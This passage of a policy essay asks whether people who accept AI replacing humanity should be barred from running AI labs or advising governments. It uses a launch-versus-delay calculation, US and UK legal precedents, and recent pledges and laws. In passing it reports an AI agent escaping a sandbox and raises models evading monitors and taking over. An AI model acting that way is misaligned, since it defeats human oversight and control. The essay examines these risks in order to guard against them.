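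The best objection to the second premise is that even chief executives may have little choice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control of society even if no AI seizes power and no leader wants it to happen. Economies and governments serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and governments need their labour. A shop sells you coffee because you have money, and you have money mainly because somebody needs your work. If AI does the work better, most income no longer goes to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want.

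Competition keeps the process going. A firm that insists on close human oversight makes slower and worse decisions than a rival that lets AI decide, so it loses business. Governments face similar pressure. Each part also weakens the others. For example, companies that have grown rich by replacing people can use the money to lobby against rules that would stop them. Kulveit and colleagues think that the process could end in human extinction and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

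Mowshowitz quotes a similar claim from an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", that organisations end up bringing about the machine future faster "no matter what the original goal". If so, replacing a successionist chief executive with someone devoted to humanity might change very little, because the new one would face the same rivals and either delegate to AI or lose to companies that did.

This objection is strong but incomplete. Kulveit and colleagues describe a drift that could take years, and a leader who can't stop it may still be able to slow it, or to decide whether to release an especially dangerous model. Slowing it would also require companies and governments to agree on limits. Governments will want to hear what the heads of the big labs think of those limits, and a head who thinks displacement would be fine has little reason to support the limits.

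Competition might even help such people rise. If the companies that hand the most over to AI tend to win, boards may come to favour leaders who don't mind doing so. Excluding those who say so openly would leave that pressure in place. The second premise therefore applies to a small number of people at frontier laboratories, and only weakly to most others, including Sutton.

### Does the belief change the decision?

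Bucar (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* that tech leaders' beliefs about the ultimate future are shaping how they develop AI. Such beliefs could influence even a successionist who is honest, competent and well informed.

Two hypothetical people run identical AI labs and agree about every fact. Each has a model ready to launch. Launching now carries a 10 percent chance that AI replaces humanity. Delaying for more safety work cuts that chance to 5 percent but loses 2 percent of the value of every outcome, perhaps because the benefits arrive later. A good human future has a value of 1, and replacement has a value of *v*, which depends on what the person deciding thinks it is worth.

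Launching is then worth 0.90 + 0.10*v*. Delaying is worth 0.98 × (0.95 + 0.05*v*), which comes to 0.931 + 0.049*v*.

| Value placed on replacement (*v*) | Launch now | Delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.931 | Delay |
| 0.5 | 0.950 | 0.956 | Delay |
| 0.8 | 0.980 | 0.970 | Launch |
| 1.2 | 1.020 | 0.990 | Launch |

The choice changes from delay to launch when *v* rises above about 0.61. Someone who thinks replacement would be worthless would delay, while someone who thinks it would be 80 percent as good as a human future would launch, even if they agree about the risk. Their forecasts could therefore be identical, so a board that checked only those would find nothing wrong with either person.

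The example also shows that successionists differ a lot. Someone with a *v* of 0.5 thinks a future without humans would be half as good as one with them, which many people would find shocking, but she makes the same choice as someone who thinks such a future would be worth nothing. Someone with a *v* of 1 sees no benefit in reducing the risk of replacement. Someone with a *v* above 1 would turn down extra safety work even if it required no sacrifice, because it makes the outcome she prefers less likely. Admirers of Faggella's worthy successor might seem to belong in this group.

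But *v* has to be the value of the replacement that would actually result if the launch went wrong. Suppose an admirer of worthy successors would value one at 1.2, but thinks only a third of accidental takeovers would produce one and the rest something worthless. Her *v* is then 0.4, and she delays. Alexander reasons in much the same way. To predict someone's decision, you therefore have to know what she thinks an accidental takeover would produce, as well as whether she would welcome an ideal successor.

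Changing the estimate of how much value a delay would lose matters just as much. Suppose someone gives replacement no value, but thinks the delay would lose 6 percent of the value of every outcome instead of 2. Delaying is now worth 0.893 to him and launching is still worth 0.900, so he launches, even though he dreads extinction and launching is the more dangerous option.

Real people do much the same. According to Fortune (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell told reporters that even the chief executives in the AI race have said the winner may well cause human extinction. Hubinger, the Anthropic safety lead, puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent. Teslo also describes an interview in which Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, predicted that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," he said.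 People who say such things may have good reasons to stay, such as believing that someone more reckless would replace them, but an outsider who knew only their fears would have guessed wrong about where they work.

Sometimes fear does change what people do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and called on other staff to rethink their work. He and the colleagues who stayed may have had very similar beliefs about the danger.

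Someone who favours exclusion can accept all of this and still say that a weak predictor is worth using when a mistake would be permanent. They can also point to effects that don't depend on a single launch decision. Sun told Qureshi about an AI figure at a conference workshop who worried less about what would happen to humans than about the possibility that "the monkeys", meaning us, might still be in charge. Another influential person told her he was far more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. She doesn't think such views are common in the laboratories, but she thinks they make safety policy harder to advance, because people who can't agree that humans should stay in control will struggle to agree on how to keep them there.

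That is probably the better version of the third premise. A successionist leader's effect on one launch is hard to predict, but a leader who doesn't care whether humans stay in control is unlikely to spend much effort over several years on keeping them in control.

### Is exclusion necessary?

The argument against milder measures, such as making leaders disclose their views or letting outsiders check their decisions, is that they mostly work by catching and correcting mistakes, and human extinction could not be corrected. This justifies being stricter with people who control the launch of an AI system than with other executives. But exclusion is justified only if it would work better than the alternatives, and there are reasons to doubt that it would.

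Successionists could avoid a penalty by keeping quiet. Many are discreet already. To attend Faggella's New York symposium, at least one journalist had to agree not to quote anyone by name except the keynote speakers, and Sun's informants spoke to her off the record. If people lost their jobs for admitting to the view, more of them would hide it, and the least honest would be the best at hiding it. Their colleagues couldn't then ask them how they would handle a decision like the one in the example.

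Making people hide successionist views can still have some benefit, though. A leader who can't say that replacement would be fine has to defend each launch as good for humans, and other people can check whether it is. He also can't openly recruit others who share his view. So a penalty might slow the spread of successionism through a company even if it failed to identify the successionists. It would do much less to constrain a single executive who keeps his views private and has the power to approve a launch.

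A penalty would also narrow inquiry. Shapiro notes that the socially acceptable response to successionists is to call them delusional or mentally ill. He thinks their arguments deserve a hearing, and he considers them before rejecting the view. People in laboratories and government might be less willing to do this in public if someone could later quote the sympathetic parts against them. Research on whether AI systems can suffer might become risky too, because anyone who concluded that they can would sound a bit like a successionist.

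Defenders of exclusion can point out that philosophers and bloggers would remain free to argue as they liked, since the penalty would apply only to certain jobs. But the people in those jobs often know the most about AI systems, and they are the ones whose reasoning the public most needs to see.

The third worry is that companies would use the rule against their rivals. The handover dispute of November 2026 shows how this might happen. Axios described "top AI executives" as pushing back against Anthropic. Mowshowitz says the phrase largely meant OpenAI, and he calls the framing uncharitable, since everyone who uses an AI agent gives it some power to decide. He also found Amodei's denial consistent with the other public statements by Amodei that he knew of. Williams looked at much the same record and did not believe the denial. If two attentive readers can disagree this much about a man who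 has published long essays on the subject, an appointments committee lobbied by a competitor is unlikely to judge a candidate's views more reliably.

Short quotations would make it worse. Gregory Conti, a political scientist at Princeton, wrote in Compact that an OpenAI employee had admitted he "would prefer" rapid self-improvement by AI and human disempowerment. Conti doesn't say what the employee would prefer this to. Preferring disempowerment to a flourishing human future would be successionism or close to it, but preferring it to extinction would be sensible.

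Even people who think successionism is dangerous disagree about how hard to fight it. The essay that explains how builders drift into the view calls it false and a moral cover for evil, but recommends arguing against it and learning to distrust ideas that make one feel heroic. In the comments, one reader reduced the essay's counter-arguments to slogans, including one that likened AI replacement to fascism, and then felt bad about "manufacturing ammunition" for a fight between the AI safety camp and people who want to speed up AI. Another replied that survival requires winning that fight, which takes good ammunition. A third warned that catchy slogans can polarise people. The second reader is right that people should openly oppose a view that might get everyone killed. But slogans are a poor basis for deciding who may hold a job, because they encourage people to look for enemies, and people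 who merely resemble successionists far outnumber actual successionists.

None of the prominent critics appears to have proposed a formal bar on successionists running laboratories or advising governments. Musk's attempt to keep DeepMind away from Page came closest, but he was trying to influence one sale. Most critics want successionist views exposed and opposed. Torres begs journalists to pay attention to how many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to replace us. Conti attacks what he calls the "ideology of technological succession" and wants to pause frontier development, which would stop everybody regardless of belief. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo asks more people to engage with the arguments and answer them.

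A comparison helps show when exclusion might still be reasonable. A trustee who manages a fund for three orphaned children might remark that it wouldn't matter if the money went to somebody cleverer. Most people would then want a different trustee, even if she had taken nothing, because the children can't supervise her and the money may be gone by the time they are old enough to read the accounts.

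A pacifist defence minister would hold beliefs that fit the job badly, and most voters would disagree with him. But the prime minister could overrule him, parliament could question him, and the generals would notice if he neglected the weapons. Some voters may have wanted a minister who would be slow to fight. He could do serious harm if an attack came on his first night in office, but otherwise people would have time to see what he was doing and stop it.

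A government adviser with successionist views is more like the minister, but with even less power, as long as the government also listens to people who disagree. The head of a laboratory is like the minister if a board and outside inspectors can see the evidence and block a launch. If he can launch by himself, on evidence that only his own staff have seen, he is like the trustee, and the public has good reason not to want him in the job.

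## Who could exclude such people, and on what grounds

The public may have good reason to want the head of an AI lab removed but no power to do it. A company can dismiss its staff, a government can choose its advisers, and a legislature can bar people from a role by law, each under different rules. Any of the three could use a belief test, which judges people by what they think about AI successors. They could also use a conduct test, which judges people by what they do, what they promise and what they can be held to.

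### Companies

Michael Druggan, an xAI employee, wrote in an exchange on X about AI replacing humanity that we could "pass the torch to the new most intelligent species". When another user said they would prefer their child to live, he replied, "Selfish tbh." He left xAI in 2025, and Musk reportedly attributed his departure to philosophical disagreements. If that was the whole reason, this is the clearest known case of a frontier laboratory applying a belief test.

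In a longer, more careful explanation, Druggan wrote that humans would coexist peacefully with superintelligence in his ideal future, and that he doesn't see extinction as an upside in itself. He thinks superintelligence would be so valuable that the risk of extinction is worth taking. His remark about the torch fits the definition of successionism, but the longer explanation is closer to accepting that risk, as many lab heads do. An employer who read only one of the two could easily misjudge him.

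American companies can usually dismiss people for their opinions. The First Amendment's protection of free speech restrains the government, not private employers, and most employees work "at will", meaning either side can end the job without giving a reason. California, where many AI companies have their offices, is stricter than most states. Its Labor Code forbids employers to make rules controlling their employees' political activities, or to use the threat of dismissal to influence their political actions. In a 1979 case about a telephone company's treatment of gay workers, the state's supreme court held that political activity includes championing a cause as well as a candidate.

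An engineer who campaigns for AI systems to have legal rights is probably engaged in politics on that reading. An engineer who remarks online that he wouldn't mind humanity being replaced is a harder case, because a court could treat the remark as either politics or just philosophy. A company would face less legal risk if it dismissed someone for something he had done at work, such as skipping a safety test.

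Benjamin De Kraker's departure from xAI shows that conduct can be disputed too. He said the company threatened to fire him unless he deleted a post, because it acknowledged that the Grok 3 model existed. He considered the post a harmless opinion and refused. xAI had already acknowledged the model publicly, Windows Central reported. Confidentiality is a good conduct rule, but an employer can apply it to a post it dislikes for other reasons.

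The engineer Devin Kim says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). In his lawsuit, quoted by Carrier Management (2026), Kim says he had warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". The wording matters because California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking. These are only Kim's allegations, but outsiders should be wary of cheering when a laboratory dismisses somebody over the future of humanity, because the next person dismissed may be the one most worried about it.

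A founder is much harder to dismiss. The year after Druggan left, Musk posted his remark about the "biological bootloader", and nobody at xAI could fire him.

When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, Fortune reported that a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its board, and that the trustees may not directly hold company stock. A board normally appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so this one could in principle remove a founder from that job. But on almost everything else, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote. Ordinary shareholders alarmed by a founder's views could sell their shares, but they couldn't outvote the co-founders.

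The founders lose this control only if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days, so dismissing one founder would not end it. The trust's power has no end date, but it can change if the company's rules change. Whether the trust can stop a bad chief executive therefore depends on who can rewrite those rules, as well as on who the trustees are.

A belief test makes most sense when a board is choosing a chief executive. An animal charity needn't appoint a director who thinks animal suffering is unimportant, and a laboratory that promises to benefit humanity can reasonably ask whether a candidate cares if humanity survives. The board can ask follow-up questions, and rejecting a candidate doesn't take away a job he already has. A conduct test is fairer for an engineer who already works there and has no say over launches, and it gives managers something they can check.

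### Government advisers

American governments have less freedom than companies to punish opinions, because the First Amendment applies to them even when they act as employers. How much less freedom they have depends on the job.

In 1981 Ardith McPherson, a clerical worker in a Texas constable's office, heard on the radio that someone had shot President Reagan. She told a colleague that if they went for him again, she hoped they would get him. The constable fired her. In *Rankin v. McPherson* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in her favour. Courts in such cases first ask whether the employee was speaking about a matter of public concern. If so, they weigh the employee's interest in speaking against the employer's interest in running the office well. McPherson had no role in making policy and no contact with the public, so her remark did little to disrupt the office's work.

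By the same reasoning, a successionist who processes travel claims at the Department of Commerce would have a strong case against exclusion. The case would be weaker for one who writes the department's rules on keeping AI under human control, because colleagues and the public could reasonably doubt that she wanted the rules to work.

*Branti v. Finkel* (1980) concerned when a public employer may take political views into account. The Supreme Court stopped a newly appointed Democratic public defender in Rockland County, New York, from dismissing two Republican assistants. It held that the employer must show that party affiliation is an appropriate requirement for doing the job effectively, and that calling the job "policymaking" or "confidential" does not settle the question. A governor may want speechwriters who share his beliefs, but party affiliation is irrelevant to coaching a state university's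 football team, even though the coach also makes policy, in a sense.

The case was about party membership, so extending it to views about AI takes some guesswork. It does suggest a sensible question, which is whether a person could do the particular job well while holding her beliefs. Someone who thought human control was a mistake would struggle to argue for it in treaty talks, but not to forecast how many chips China will make next year. Presidents and ministers also have much more freedom to choose their closest advisers than a county office has to dismiss its lawyers.

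The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership of most federal committees that include outside advisers to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions to be performed. The act does not entitle every viewpoint to a seat, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce the requirement. But a blanket ban on successionists would fit badly with the requirement, as would a committee made up of Faggella's guests. One successionist on a committee of fifteen might even be useful, because the other members would have to explain why they disagreed.

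Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, would be hard to classify under a rule that excluded people for their beliefs. His 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* asks whether we should be happy for AIs that flourish on their own terms even though their preferences differ from ours. Christiano wrote that he spent most of his time on making AI aligned, but that building such AIs was a plausible "plan B". If forced to guess, he thought this might recover about 25 percent of the value lost by building unaligned AI, though with more thought the figure could fall to zero or rise above 90 percent.

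He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of aligned AI. That standard is demanding because, if extinction is worth nothing, such an AI has to be worth at least nine tenths as much as an aligned one. He was also thinking mainly about what successors would do with the rest of the universe, and less about what would happen to people on Earth.

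In the essay, the philosopher takes the possibility of a "good successor" seriously, but he doesn't say that it would be acceptable for whatever AI we happen to build to replace us. He guesses that replacement has a value of 0.25, well below the 0.61 needed to favour launching in the earlier example, so on those numbers he would delay. Someone looking for successionists could read too much into the phrase "good successor", but calling him a successionist would go beyond what he wrote.

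He met opposition in government for a different reason. VentureBeat reported in March 2024, citing unnamed sources, that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology were threatening to resign over his expected appointment to the US AI Safety Institute. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism, and to longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority), would compromise the institute's objectivity. The reported complaint about his associations gave little indication of how he would do the job. The Commerce Department named him the institute's head of AI safety the following month.

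Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, describing these figures as rough statements of belief, not the output of a model. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that most people could die if we permanently lost control of superintelligence. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

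That is a conduct test, and so far he would do well on it. His committee can halt the release of an OpenAI model under terms that Delaware's attorney general secured in October 2025. Giving someone doubtful the power to stop a release is safer than giving them the power to order one. A successionist on the committee could fail to object to a dangerous model, which would matter in a close vote, but couldn't release one alone.

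### A law barring people from the role

Congress has tried before to keep people with alarming beliefs out of influential private jobs. A 1959 law made it a crime for a member of the Communist Party to serve as a trade union officer. Prosecutors charged Archie Brown, a San Francisco longshoreman who had been openly Communist for decades, after he won a seat on his local union's executive board. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Supreme Court struck the law down as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people or a group without a trial. Congress could bar people from union office for harmful acts, but it couldn't decide that all members of one party were likely to commit them.

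In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on Communist Party members working in defence plants, which had been applied to Eugene Robel, a machinist at a Seattle shipyard. The justices accepted that the government could protect sensitive work from sabotage, but the ban also covered members whose work wasn't sensitive and members who rejected the party's unlawful aims. A law against successionists would have both faults. It would also be harder to apply, because successionists have no formal membership to identify them by.

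Other dangerous industries do screen people, mostly by looking at other things. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority must approve the senior managers of banks before they take up their posts, and it asks whether each one is "fit and proper". It examines three things:

- honesty, integrity and reputation, including past convictions and whether the person has misled a regulator;
- competence and capability, including training and experience;
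- financial soundness, such as whether the person has failed to pay court-ordered debts.

A banker could pass the Financial Conduct Authority's fitness test even if he argued in a newspaper that society would be better off without private banks. He would be more likely to fail for misleading the regulator. In 2023 the authority banned Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, from senior posts in finance after finding that he had recklessly approved a misleading letter to it about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.

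Screening for nuclear work is more intrusive. Before someone can enter the protected areas of an American nuclear power plant without an escort, the plant's operator must check their identity, employment, credit and criminal record, ask others about their character, and arrange a psychological assessment. The operator also tests staff for drugs and alcohol, and supervisors watch for changes in behaviour. These checks are meant to establish whether the person is trustworthy and reliable.

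Supporters of exclusion have a good argument. An applicant to a nuclear plant who told the psychologist that a meltdown would be no great loss would probably not pass, and few people would call that persecution. His answer casts doubt on whether he would try to prevent an accident at the plant. An applicant who hoped solar farms would replace nuclear plants by 2080 should have no trouble, because he has only expressed a view about energy. Likewise, a laboratory head who is indifferent to his own next model escaping control is more worrying than one who hopes for a worthy successor someday.

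Neither Britain nor the United States licenses the heads of AI laboratories. If either did, a regulator could reasonably require anyone with the power to release a frontier model to show that they had followed safety procedures, told regulators the truth and acted on bad test results. It could also ask how they would respond if the next model started evading its monitors. The regulator would ask this because the job involves handling such situations, though the answer would also reveal something about the person's beliefs.

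### Duties that apply whatever a person believes

A government could also leave the person in place and limit what he can do. The simplest limit is disclosure. Asking "Are you a successionist?" invites a careful candidate to hide his views, so it would be better to make leaders put their decision rules on record. A board could ask how much delay a chief executive would accept to halve the risk of losing control of a model, and who could overrule him. He might still lie, but the board could compare his answer with what he did at the next launch.

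A promise to keep humans in control would go further if somebody could enforce it. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published such a promise in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It says that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two wrote they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

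They propose loosening the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and requiring a laboratory to show it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

The pledge binds nobody. As Constantin points out, it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Perplexity is also a weak yardstick, because it measures how capable a model is and doesn't directly measure whether people can control it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also headed *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the pledge a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI has shown some willingness to stop. In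 September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a sandbox (a closed test environment), at what it called a real competitive cost. But the pause was voluntary, so OpenAI could decide not to pause next time.

On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

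These are all about conduct, and a laboratory run by a successionist could meet them. The compact also doesn't bind anyone, since governments have yet to agree to it, and G20 agreements are usually political commitments that no court enforces. For now Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the help of Britain's AI Security Institute in testing their models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated British law, so even British companies may not face a legal duty for some time.

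California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI wrote its pledge into that framework in precise terms, the state could sue the company for breaking it. OpenAI could easily afford a $1 million penalty, but a public finding that it had broken its pledge might concern it more.

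Outside assessors can make such duties harder to evade, provided they see the evidence before a launch and can report their findings without the company's permission. They would be most useful with a leader who didn't care whether humans stayed in control, since that leader has the least reason to look for problems. But an assessor who can only publish a report can't stop a launch, and the model may already be released by the time anyone has read the report.

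Someone therefore needs the power to block the launch and to remove a leader who goes ahead anyway. A board can write both powers into a chief executive's contract, but that offers little protection if he controls the board. If a founder has enough votes to choose his own directors, a regulator would have to hold the power, as in British banking, where the Financial Conduct Authority can ban a person from the industry no matter how many shares he owns.
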